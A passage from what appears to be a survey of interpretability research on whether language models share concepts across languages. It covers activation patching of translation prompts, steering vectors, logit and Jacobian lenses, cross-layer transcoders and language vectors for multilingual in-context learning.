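Vectors can transfer between data types even when a model represents those types differently. Zeng and colleagues found a clear gap between their models' states for text and for pictures, even where vectors for the same contrast pointed in similar directions. The closer the directions were, the better the vectors transferred. They also cite earlier findings that vision models often use separate components for the same task in text and in images. Other work they cite found that facts edited on the text side mostly fail to appear in generated pictures.

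Even the directions that represent the same emotion can differ considerably between text and images. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion vectors from text with emotion vectors from photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, their cosine similarity was about 0.24, which is far above chance but means that the vectors still point in largely different directions.

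Yet adding the text vectors at the image positions was nearly as effective as adding the image vectors. On two sets of photographs, the text vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 and 4.77. With natural logarithms, these increases make the emotion about 430 and 120 times as probable. InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3 gave comparable results.

If only the shared part mattered, a text vector of equal length would push along the image vector's direction about a quarter as strongly. Either that smaller push is enough, or the rest of the text vector also makes the emotion more likely in some other way. It could, for example, promote the emotion word itself, which is also what the researchers measured. Including a second emotion in the same picture and leaving it unsteered, like the blue half of Wu and colleagues' images, would help to distinguish these explanations.

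## Can the concept be changed while the output language stays the same?

The concept can be changed for single nouns in translation prompts. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 a prompt that called for the Chinese word for "lemon". When they inserted hidden states from prompts in other languages about books, the model produced the Chinese word for "book". Other researchers have kept the concept and changed the language. There is much less evidence for anything longer or more abstract than a single noun.

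### A concept part and a language part

A steering vector has predictable effects across languages only if it can change what a text means without also changing its language. That would follow if every hidden state were a simple sum:

h = h(concept) + h(language)

The subtraction that produces a steering vector would then remove the language part completely, so English and Spanish trigger words would give the same vector, h(good) − h(bad).

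Real vectors are not identical in this way. The topic vectors of Schut and colleagues had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages, so either the estimates contain errors or the sum lacks a term:

h = h(concept) + h(language) + h(concept, language)

The extra term represents whatever is specific to one concept in one language, such as a shade of meaning that "Bueno" has and "Good" lacks. Subtraction does not remove this term, but steering across languages can still work if it is small compared with the concept part. Steering becomes unreliable as the term grows.

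Dumas and colleagues describe a stricter case in which the concept part and the language part lie in perpendicular subspaces. A researcher could then change either part without changing the other. The invented model with one coordinate for language and one for sentiment has this property.

### A book prompt and a lemon prompt

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of translation prompts to find out where Llama 2 7B stores the two kinds of information. Each prompt contained five example translations and then a new word, in the format Wendler and colleagues had used. In one illustrative pair, the model has to translate a German word for "book" into Italian in the book prompt, and a French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the lemon prompt. Both prompts end with the opening quotation mark of the missing answer.

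The researchers copied the hidden state at that quotation mark from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and let the remaining layers run. They repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 concepts in place of "book" and 38 in place of "lemon". Many concepts have several acceptable translations (French has "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" for "shop"), so they took translations from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of the tokens that begin these words. They left out pairs whose possible answers shared a first token.

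| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state changed the output language but not the concept. At that stage the state evidently makes later layers produce Italian, while the model still gets the concept from the rest of the lemon prompt. After layer 16, the copied state determines both the language and the concept.

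Copying a state from an early layer changed nothing. As a control, the researchers built prompts with the same layout but filled them with random words from random languages, so there was nothing to translate. Copying states from these prompts also did no damage up to layer 11. This suggests that, up to that layer, the state at the quotation mark encodes only that an answer goes there.

The middle stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that these models determine the language and the word in overlapping layers, rather than in the clear sequence seen in Llama 2 7B.

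### Getting "book" in Chinese

This experiment never produced "book" in Chinese. At the quotation mark, the model represents the output language at an earlier layer than the word, so any state from a layer late enough to contain "book" also contains the instruction to write Italian.

The researchers therefore patched an earlier position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the state there from a chosen layer onward, because the quotation mark seems to collect information about the word over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", so the concept had changed while the output language stayed the same.

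This result has two possible explanations. The model may represent the concept of a book independently of German, and have late layers that can express any concept in Chinese. Alternatively, it may represent something like "book, in German" and apply a procedure for translating from German into Chinese. For ten languages, the first explanation requires ten procedures, one per output language, while the second requires 90, one for each ordered pair of languages. Learning 90 procedures would be wasteful, but that alone does not rule out the second explanation.

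To decide between the accounts, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states from five book prompts. Their input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and their output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If the simple sum holds, then

average state = h(book) + average of the language parts

and the concept survives intact. Under the entangled account, averaging could destroy it. Suppose a model represents "book" as (2, 0) in German and (0, 2) in Dutch. The average is (1, 1), which may represent no concept at all, or a different one.

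The averaged state gave the Chinese word for "book" an even higher probability than a state from a single German-to-Italian prompt did. The paper plots these probabilities as curves and does not list the values. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not raise the probability in this way, so the benefit came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the averaging to a majority vote, in which the other languages can make up for one where the model represents the word poorly. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

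The test is evidence against strong entanglement between concepts and languages, but it would probably miss mild entanglement. Suppose that the five language versions of a concept have pairwise cosines of 0.8 and that the part specific to each language is unrelated to the rest. Each version then has a cosine of about 0.89 with the part they share, and their average has a cosine of about 0.98 with it. Averaging would help even though every version contains something specific to its language. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways than their experiment can detect.

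The choice of languages also weakens the evidence slightly, because one of the five averaged prompts had Chinese input. A fifth of the average therefore came from the model's state for the Chinese word for "book", which is the word it then had to write.

### Writing a definition

A high probability for one token is a narrow success, so Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model could write a whole definition from an averaged concept. The prompt listed words with their definitions, such as "apple" followed by a description of a fruit, and ended with a word to be defined. They replaced that word's states at all layers with the average for a different concept. The 200 concepts were all things that are easy to picture.

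The researchers scored each definition by how similar its sentence vector was to those of the dictionary definitions of the inserted concept. Definitions from inserted states were about as good as, and sometimes better than, those Llama 2 7B wrote when given the word itself. States averaged over several languages did slightly better than single states. The pattern held for definitions in English, Chinese and French, and they saw the same trends in Aya and Gemma 2 2B.

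The results were similar whether the inserted states came from translation prompts or definition prompts, so the model seems to form similar representations of a word for both tasks. This is harder to explain by separate procedures for translating between particular pairs of languages, because writing a definition does not involve a language pair.

However, the concepts were simple and probably have close equivalents in every language tested. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. For such a word, the term specific to one concept in one language might be large.

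### When shared concepts form during training

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model begins with separate concepts for each language and merges them later, or shares concepts from early on. It repeats the averaging experiment on 26 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. English made up half of the training text for most of the training.

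They also widened the test, using 256 pairs of concepts that covered 398 different nouns, including abstract ones, with human translations. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. They excluded English and both languages of the prompt being patched from the averages. For a French-to-English prompt, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Mandarin, Cantonese, Polish, Russian, Estonian and Finnish. This closes the gap in the earlier design when English is the output, because no averaged state came from an English word.

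For most pairs of languages, at checkpoints from early in training onward, the model wrote the inserted concept correctly at least as often as it translated the same word without patching. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the 4 trillion in the full training. Many outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish, so the shared concepts did not exist at the start of training but formed soon after.

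Körner and colleagues also inserted states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If EuroLLM had built up English concepts first and attached other languages to them later, these states should have worked better than the averages from other languages for a long early period. When the output was English, they did work best at first, but the averages worked nearly as well. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the English states did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse. The researchers conclude that concepts specific to one language do not appear much earlier than shared ones.

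Patching improved on ordinary translation most when the answer was in English, less when it was in Chinese and least when it was in Russian. The input language mattered much less, as expected if the patch skips most of the processing of the input. A model may therefore connect a language well to shared concepts when processing it as input, but less well when generating it.

Experiments on two larger models gave similar results. Apertus 8B, which was trained on more than 1,800 languages, passed the test at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B was trained on an English collection that probably contained some text in other languages by accident. It also passed, but its accuracy kept rising during training, and the English states generally worked better than the averages. The shared concepts seem to form later and stay more tied to English when a model is trained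 on little text in other languages.

### What averaging improves

Native speakers who reviewed the outputs of Körner and colleagues' experiment found that some of the apparent gains came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, rather than from better translation in the usual sense. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model wrote "avocado" where the word list expected "attorney", and with the averaged state it wrote "attorney". Similarly, its translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists in only one or a few of them, leaving the most widely shared sense.

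The averages also made the model less likely to copy the source word. The French word "tour" can mean "tower", but the unpatched model repeated "tour", which is also an English word. With the patch, it wrote "tower". Such cases raise the score even if the model could have translated the word correctly in a clearer context, and they may explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found.

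If anything, changes like these support the case for shared concepts, because a state built without any French or English words led the model to a specific English word in a French-to-English prompt. But they also show that a higher score after averaging is a poor measure of how clean the underlying concepts are.

The method worked less well for rare words. When the input was French or Spanish, patching produced more errors than ordinary translation for the least frequent concepts. Körner and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of rare concepts are poorly aligned across languages, so averaging blurs them. More of the wrong answers were related to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt", than were completely wrong, which suggests that the averages contained part of the meaning.

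When the inserted state came from the same pair of languages as the prompt, accuracy was no higher than in ordinary translation. Körner and colleagues take this to mean that some information from the original prompt remained after patching and interfered.

### The order depends on the task

When Llama 2 translates a word, it determines the output language in earlier layers than the word itself. Fierro and colleagues (2025) studied how multilingual models recall facts and also found that language and content enter at different layers, but Dumas and colleagues note that in that study content enters first. According to Schut and colleagues, the Fierro study shows that a model gathers information about the subject in much the same way in every language, but the step that extracts the answer depends on the language.

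A translation prompt with five examples makes the output language clear before the model reaches the last word, whereas a factual question may leave it open until the model has found the answer. This is one possible reason for the difference in results, although Fierro and colleagues also studied other models with a more balanced mix of training languages. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments on whole sentences, the timing also varied with the output language, and English was settled earlier than the others.

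A different order is compatible with separate concept and language parts, but it means that a layer where a vector changes the concept without changing the language in one task may be the wrong layer in another.

### Mixing two languages in one state

Schut and colleagues tested the simple sum on facts about capital cities. If it holds, the states for an English and a Dutch question about Canada's capital are

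h(English question) = h(Ottawa) + h(English)

h(Dutch question) = h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

A mixture with a share α of the Dutch state then keeps the whole of the fact and blends only the languages:

h(mixture) = h(Ottawa) + α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

The researchers mixed states for pairs of languages from English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They counted an answer as correct if it named the right city in either language. They added instructions to the prompts because the models otherwise tended to continue "The capital of Canada is" with a description such as "beautiful".

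For most models, accuracy with the mixed states was between the accuracies for the two languages. The models did not lose the fact at intermediate mixtures, as they might have if the states were strongly entangled. Schut and colleagues conclude that the languages probably share a representation of the fact.

Some of this success could occur without any shared representation. Close to the output, a token's score is a dot product with the state, so its score for a mixture of two states is the same mixture of its two original scores. If "Ottawa" has the highest score for both questions, it must also have the highest score for every mixture of the two states. English, French, German and Dutch all spell "Ottawa" the same way, and they share spellings for many other capitals. Mixing is a stronger test in earlier layers, because the computation that follows is not a simple weighted sum, and for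 Mandarin, which writes the names in different characters.

All four models were most likely to answer in English, and Mixtral and Gemma were least likely to answer in Dutch. A state halfway between Dutch and English therefore does not make the two languages equally likely in the output. Schut and colleagues see this bias towards English as a sign of English-centred processing, but a model trained mostly on English text may also favour English words simply because they are more common in that text.

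They also looked for where in the model the facts are available. They added noise to the name of the country until the model no longer gave the capital, then restored the clean states one position and layer at a time to see which brought the answer back. The states that did were in similar layers for every language. This is consistent with the languages sharing one store of facts, but separate stores could also occupy the same layers.

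### Changing the language and keeping the word

The reverse intervention keeps the concept and replaces only the language. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-3-8B with lists of English words and their translations into French or Spanish. The prompts never named the language, so the model had to infer from a list containing "water → eau" that the next answer should be French.

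The researchers collected states from layer 30, near the end of the model, and looked for the directions that varied most closely with the expected answers. They needed only 92 dimensions out of 4,096 to capture 98% of this relationship. They then took the state from a French list and the state from a Spanish list, and exchanged only the part that lies in those 92 dimensions:

h ← h + P(h′ − h)

Here h′ is the state from the other list, and P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen dimensions and discards the rest. For comparison, they exchanged the whole state, and also only the remaining 4,004 dimensions. The table shows how often the answer switched to the other language's correct word, in percent:

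| Part exchanged | French to Spanish | Spanish to French |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| 92 dimensions | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| Other 4,004 dimensions | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without any intervention, the model gave the right French word 73.0% of the time and the right Spanish word 72.0%. Exchanging about 2% of the dimensions was therefore nearly as effective as giving the model a different list. The effect depended on the directions chosen, not on how much of the state changed.

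Those directions may contain more than the language. A choice between two languages needs only one dimension, so 92 could also encode the answer itself. Late in the model, the state from a Spanish list probably already favours "agua", so exchanging the state along those directions may insert that word instead of a general instruction to write Spanish. A researcher could test this by taking the 92 dimensions from a Spanish list ending in a different word, such as "house". If they contain only the language, the model should still answer "agua" for "water".

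A second test in the same study gave lower figures for what seems to be the same replacement. Tang and colleagues inserted French states into runs on Spanish lists and scored the French answers. Accuracy was 52.6% when they inserted the whole state, 29.6% for the 92 dimensions and 0.7% for the remaining dimensions. They attribute the lower accuracy of the 92 dimensions to information about words and output that lies outside them, but this does not explain why the whole state also did worse than in the exchange test. The 92 dimensions did far better than the rest in both tests, but the results differ on how much of the switch those dimensions can produce.

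### Swapping parts of an antonym task

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the same idea in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The question has three separable parts: an operation (finding an opposite), a word to apply it to and a language for the answer.

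They worked with features instead of whole hidden states. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning, like the directions a sparse autoencoder finds. According to a summary by Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activate when the question is asked in different languages.

Lindsey and colleagues then turned down the features for one part of the task and turned up others in their place, changing the operation from finding an opposite to finding a synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer. If the parts are independent, replacing "small" with the same "hot" features should produce the French word for "cold" in a French question and the Chinese word in a Chinese one. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that all three kinds of swap worked well, but that a swap could require about four times the activation.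 Because swaps can need such strong activation, they are better evidence that the parts can be exchanged than of how much each feature contributes in ordinary use.

A related experiment suggests that this arrangement does not depend on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and broke the models down into features in a similar way. The models used highly similar features across languages and converted them into output in a particular language in later layers. Models trained without any English had the same kind of shared structure.

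In Claude, though, Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features connect more directly to English words, while answers in other languages depend more on additional features for expressing a concept in that language. They describe English as the default in this sense. A concept of largeness shared by all the languages can still lead to "large" unless something else in the model redirects it to "grand" or 大.

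## Is the shared space English, or only easiest to read in English?

The experiments so far fit better with a shared space that is easiest to read in English than with one that is itself English, although English still has an advantage at the output and in some steering tests. Neither steering nor the logit lens can settle the question alone, because in either case we would expect English trigger words to work and English words to appear in the middle layers.

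### Three positions and their predictions

Schut and colleagues list three hypotheses about the space a model works in. It could be centred on English (or whichever language dominated training), belong to no language, or depend on the input language. They argue for the English-centred space, while Dumas and colleagues argue for language-neutral concepts. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) argues that models, especially larger ones, often work in a subspace of the input language.

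For a model trained mostly on English, the three positions predict different results, provided that all the vectors are equally long and equally accurate:

| Experiment | English-centred | Language-neutral | Specific to each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish vectors on Spanish text | English works better | Both work equally well | Spanish works better |
| English and Spanish vectors on English text | English works better | Both work equally well | English works better |
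| Concept state averaged over languages other than English | Less usable than the English state | At least as usable | Mostly unusable |

Wu and colleagues say that the dominant language "scaffolds" the shared space, by which they mean only that the logit lens can, to an extent, interpret the space in that language. Together with their claim that translations lie close together, this rules out a model that keeps Chinese and English in unconnected regions. Scaffolding in this sense is compatible with both an English-centred space and a neutral one. It does not imply that a model converts a Chinese sentence into English before working on it, although their remark that an English-dominant model "thinks" in English (the quotation marks are theirs) can easily be read that way.

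Schut and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues disagree partly because they set different standards. Schut and colleagues expect vectors from every language to steer equally well, while Dumas and colleagues ask only whether the model can still use a concept after it is averaged across languages. A space whose concepts lean towards English, without being English, could meet Dumas's standard but not Schut's. Dumas and colleagues also tested mostly single nouns, while Schut and colleagues tested open-ended sentences.

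### What subtraction removes

Subtracting the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good" cancels the general English part of both. If little else in the difference is specific to English, steering with it should succeed even in a language-neutral space.

Steering can work even when the two languages are far apart. In the invented model with one coordinate for language and one for sentiment, the Spanish text is at 2 on the language coordinate. If it were at 200, adding (0, 1) would favour "bueno" over "malo" by just as much. Successful steering therefore shows that a contrast has the same direction in both languages and that later layers respond to it in the same way. To show that the languages are close together, we have to compare the states of translations.

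One test is to steer with only the part of an English vector that vectors from other languages lack. If the shared space is English-centred, this part should be useful even on German or Chinese text. When Liu and colleagues isolated it in Qwen3-8B, steering with it did not make English text more figurative. But they applied each language's distinct part only to text in that language, so the result does not show what the English part would do to German text. Qwen3 is also a poor test case because its developers trained it on a lot of Chinese text.

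Comparisons between languages also depend on how consistent the examples used to make each vector are. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. Steering worked better when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions.

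The same measure could show whether the English lead that Schut and colleagues found comes from cleaner vectors. A researcher would check whether the differences from the ten English sentences for "animal" agree with one another more closely than the Dutch ones do. The similarities that Schut and colleagues report are between languages, so they don't answer this question.

### Naming a neutral state

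Wendler and colleagues propose that English words are merely the nearest labels for neutral concepts, which would explain the logit-lens readings even if the shared space is not English. Other methods of reading hidden states can serve as a check on the logit lens. Wu and colleagues left trained methods to future work, noting that they can express more but may overfit. Bayazit and colleagues have since found that other methods give English less weight when applied to the same states.

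*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, the two compute

logit lens: softmax(U h)

Jacobian lens: softmax(U J h)

where U contains the unembeddings. J is a matrix that estimates how a small change in h changes the final hidden state, at the same position and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. J corrects for changes of coordinates between layers, so the Jacobian lens can find meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens can.

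But the lens doesn't remove the bias towards English. Its basic form can still only label directions with single tokens, which puts languages whose words take several tokens at a disadvantage. The average also depends on the prompts. If most of them are in English, a language-neutral direction for water will mostly have made the English word more likely, and the lens will label that direction "water".

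The same work describes an intervention that could help answer this question. It swaps a hidden state's values along the lens vectors of two words and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In a French sentence about the weather, a researcher could swap "hot" and "cold", then repeat the test with "chaud" and "froid". The English pair should change the French output more if processing is centred on English, while the two pairs should have about the same effect if the concepts are language-neutral.

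### Features that respond to several languages

Another solution is to avoid the vocabulary. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, so it did not favour English.

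A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates a model's feed-forward parts with a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Harrasse and colleagues counted how often each feature was active in text from each language, using 600,000 short sequences balanced across the five. They then scored it by

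H = −(1/log 5) Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language l. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This held for every training mixture, including the one with 90% English, and the researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. They also found it in a model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, where the scores peaked at layers 5 and 6.

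This is good evidence that a shared space can form without English, and the frequency of English words in the vocabulary cannot explain it. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a property of the architecture, but their 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer, which suggests that depth matters too. The 12-layer models are also small, with about 178 million parameters. The score also doesn't measure how a feature affects the output. A feature that responds to every language could still make an English word more likely, and the researchers accept that English-dominant models may align preferentially with English.

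Some features are also specific to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a steering vector at a token only when the features for the language to be changed are active there. Any multilingual model must represent which language it is processing, so these features are compatible with all three positions.

### Vectors that take an unusual route

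Because a strong vector can push a hidden state outside its normal range, removing a direction is a better test of what the model ordinarily uses than adding one:

h ← h − (h · v) v

where v has length 1. If Spanish text loses its positive or negative tone when a researcher removes the English sentiment direction, the model was using that direction already. Wu and colleagues only added vectors in their Spanish and Chinese experiment, so they do not have this evidence for sentiment.

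*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that removing the vector for the language in use made both models it tested revert to English, and that steering towards English was much easier than steering away from it. Its proposed explanation is that training on mostly English text biases both the unembeddings and the model's default processing towards English, and that late layers must suppress this bias to write Chinese or Spanish. English could then be the default output language even if the concepts in the middle layers were language-neutral. In one example, steering changed a refusal from Spanish to English, but the model still refused.

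Activation patching avoids large multipliers, though the averaged activations that Dumas and colleagues and Körner and colleagues inserted may still be states that no single prompt would produce. The models could use these averages, including when Körner and colleagues left English out. This is hard to reconcile with processing that depends on English words, although the experiments cover only single words and short definitions.

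### Evidence for separate languages

Lim and colleagues started from the practical problem that a model may answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion) on multiple-choice questions covering reading comprehension (Belebele), general knowledge (mMMLU) and common sense (mHellaSwag). Each question and its four options were in the same language, and the model answered with a letter.

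For the smallest Qwen model, the results in percent were:

| Test | Number of languages | Accuracy | Correct answers also correct in another language | Wrong answers repeated in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 122 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 27.8 |
| mMMLU | 15 | 47.8 | 66.2 | 44.0 |
| mHellaSwag | 10 | 52.9 | 66.3 | 38.5 |

If answers in different languages were unrelated, the fourth column would equal the accuracy, and the last would be about 16% or 17%. Both are higher, so the answers are related. But on Belebele, the overlap in correct answers is only 8 points higher than it would be if they were unrelated, and some of that overlap must come from questions that are easy in every language. Larger models were more accurate, but their consistency across languages improved little for their size.

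To look inside the models, Lim and colleagues used the logit lens on every fourth layer. They compared the probability of the full answers in the language of the prompt with that of their English translations:

log [p(native answers) / p(English answers)]

A positive value means the hidden state favours the native language. In Gemma 2B and 9B and Qwen 3B, the value was negative in the middle layers, as in most earlier logit-lens studies. In Gemma 27B it was positive from layer 22 onward, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar trend. In most cases, the English readings identified the correct answer more accurately and more steadily.

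This can be reconciled with Schut and colleagues' finding that Gemma-2-27B passed more words through English than any other model they tested. They counted a word if a close English match appeared at any layer, while Lim and colleagues compared the two languages layer by layer. A model could have English matches at a few layers and still favour the native language from layer 22. Wu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile, since English was as prominent in the middle layers of their 70-billion-parameter models as in those of the smaller ones.

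The prompts may explain some of the difference. They list the answer options in the native language and never show the English translations, so a model can raise the native-language probabilities just by preparing to copy from the prompt. Wendler and colleagues had already found that English is less prominent when a model only has to repeat a word. Lim and colleagues could test for copying by listing the options in one language and asking the question in another.

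They also checked whether languages with a higher native-to-English ratio received less transfer, meaning that the model answered fewer of the questions in them that it had answered correctly in other languages. These are the correlations for Qwen 2.5:

| Model | Belebele | mMMLU | mHellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| 7B | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 32B | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Most of the correlations are negative, as Lim and colleagues expected. The strongest come from the test with only ten languages, and on the test with 122 languages the relationship disappears in the largest model. For Gemma on mHellaSwag, the correlation was −1.0 in the smallest model, 0.1 in the middle one and −0.9 in the largest, which shows how unstable a correlation based on ten data points can be.

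A third factor, the amount of training text, could also produce the correlation. Languages with little training text tend to have lower accuracy, and their words often split into more tokens. Lim and colleagues average the probability over an answer's tokens, giving the model the earlier tokens each time. Later fragments of a word are easy to predict, so this average may be inflated for languages whose words split heavily. Harrasse and colleagues attribute weak performance in Arabic to similar fragmentation, since the first layers of their models used their capacity to reassemble words. They also found weak late-layer features for languages other than English. A model can therefore do worse in Arabic without having a separate space for it.

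Lim and colleagues also projected the hidden states for 50 Belebele questions onto a few main directions. In Gemma 9B, the languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38, though Yoruba stayed apart. In Gemma 27B, they overlapped partly between layers 14 and 26 and then formed tighter clusters. These clusters show that the language part of the state is large, but the concept part could still be the same in every cluster, because adding the two parts together would produce the same pattern.

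### Pushing the state towards English

Steering gave Lim and colleagues a more direct test. For each language, they subtracted the state at the end of a question from the state at the end of its English version, averaged the differences over 50 questions, and added the result while the model answered new ones:

h ← h + γ · mean[h(English question) − h(native question)]

A positive γ pushes the state towards English, and a negative γ pushes it away. The answer is always a letter, so the vector cannot raise the score just by changing the output language.

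In Gemma 2B, accuracy rose with γ and peaked when γ was between 2 and 3. The model's answers also matched its English answers more often. Steering away from English significantly reduced accuracy. Steering had the most effect in the middle layers, and on Belebele the largest gains went to Latin-script languages that had started with low accuracy. Larger models gained less. In Qwen 32B, steering towards English on mMMLU and mHellaSwag could make answers more consistent but less accurate.

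These results support the idea that the smaller models have a useful shared space, but they don't show that the space is English. At γ = 1, the vector moves the average native state onto the average English state at that layer. The best settings moved it two or three times as far, to a region that ordinary English questions don't usually reach. The vector may also contain something other than language, such as a clearer signal to answer with a letter. Steering Swahili questions towards Spanish would be a good control, because if the shared space is language-neutral, any well-learned language could help. Lim and colleagues report only vectors towards and away from English, and no random vectors.

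Their explanation that the larger models store knowledge separately in each language is also only one possibility. They suggest two others: these models may have had less room to improve, or their hidden states may be less suited to simple addition.

### The mirrored test

If the shared space is centred on the dominant language, then in a Chinese-dominant model, Chinese words should steer English text better than English words do. Wu and colleagues studied one Chinese-dominant model, Baichuan-2, but report sentiment steering only for Llama-2 and Llama-3. They show that the words in the middle layers change with the dominant language, but not that the best steering language changes too.

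The Qwen3 experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Laurent and colleagues come close to testing this, but their results differ. Liu and colleagues found a slight advantage for Chinese vectors on English text, while Laurent and colleagues found that English words worked better than pooled ones on Chinese text. Qwen3 is also not a straightforward Chinese-dominant counterpart to Llama, because its middle layers shift towards English on some tasks.

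*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compares English and Chinese as sources for steering a model's router. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and the router chooses which ones process a token. Steering with English patterns improved average performance by 1.9%, compared with 0.7% for Chinese patterns. English helped French, Spanish and Swahili but not Japanese, which Chinese did help. The best source therefore depended on the target language, which is hard to reconcile with a single English centre. However, this intervention changes which experts a model uses rather than which concept it expresses.

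A full mirrored test would use the same trigger words in Llama-2 and Baichuan-2, and steer text in each language with both English and Chinese vectors of equal length. Using the same words would control for badly chosen translations, because if "good" is a better trigger than 好, it should be better in both models. If English vectors worked better in Llama-2 and Chinese vectors worked better in Baichuan-2, the likely reason would be each model's dominant language.

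Even then, Baichuan-2 might produce cleaner vectors from Chinese, the most common language in its training data. The test would therefore need many word pairs in each language, and a reversal would favour a space centred on the dominant language only if it persisted with that many pairs.

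## What is gained by shifting a model's representations between English and another language?

Shifting hidden states from one language towards another can raise a model's accuracy in a weaker language by a few percentage points and make it answer in the language the user asked for. In several experiments, however, translating the question or changing the prompt worked as well or better. Some shifts made the model less reliable at answering in the intended language, worsened the text or lowered accuracy on questions about local culture.

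### The language vector

A sentiment vector compares two meanings in one language, whereas a language vector compares one meaning in two languages. For Spanish it is

v(Spanish) = mean[h(Spanish text) − h(English text)]

where the average runs over pairs of translations. The subtraction removes what the two texts have in common, and averaging over many pairs removes most of what is peculiar to single sentences. In the invented model with one coordinate for language and one for sentiment, "Good" has the state (−1, 0.6). If "Bueno" has the state (1, 0.6), the language vector is (2, 0), which changes the language and leaves the sentiment alone. Real translations also differ in word order and number of tokens, so a real language vector may contain more than the language.

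### Moving English examples towards the question's language

A model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Good examples are easy to find in English but often scarce in the language of the question. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) kept the examples in English and added the language vector to the examples' hidden states, to make them resemble those of examples in the question's language.

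They tested three models on school mathematics (MGSM), arithmetic word problems (MSVAMP) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), in 19 languages overall. To compute each vector, they ran the model on parallel sets of six questions and answers and averaged the states over all tokens. They chose the layer, strength and token positions for each language on separate questions, and left the model unsteered if no setting helped. These are the average accuracies in percent:

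| Model | Task | English examples | English examples, steered | Examples in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MGSM | 61.0 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XNLI | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MSVAMP | 65.8 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MGSM | 69.0 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XNLI | 74.8 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MSVAMP | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MGSM | 81.6 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
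| Qwen2.5-14B | XNLI | 72.7 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MSVAMP | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.0 |

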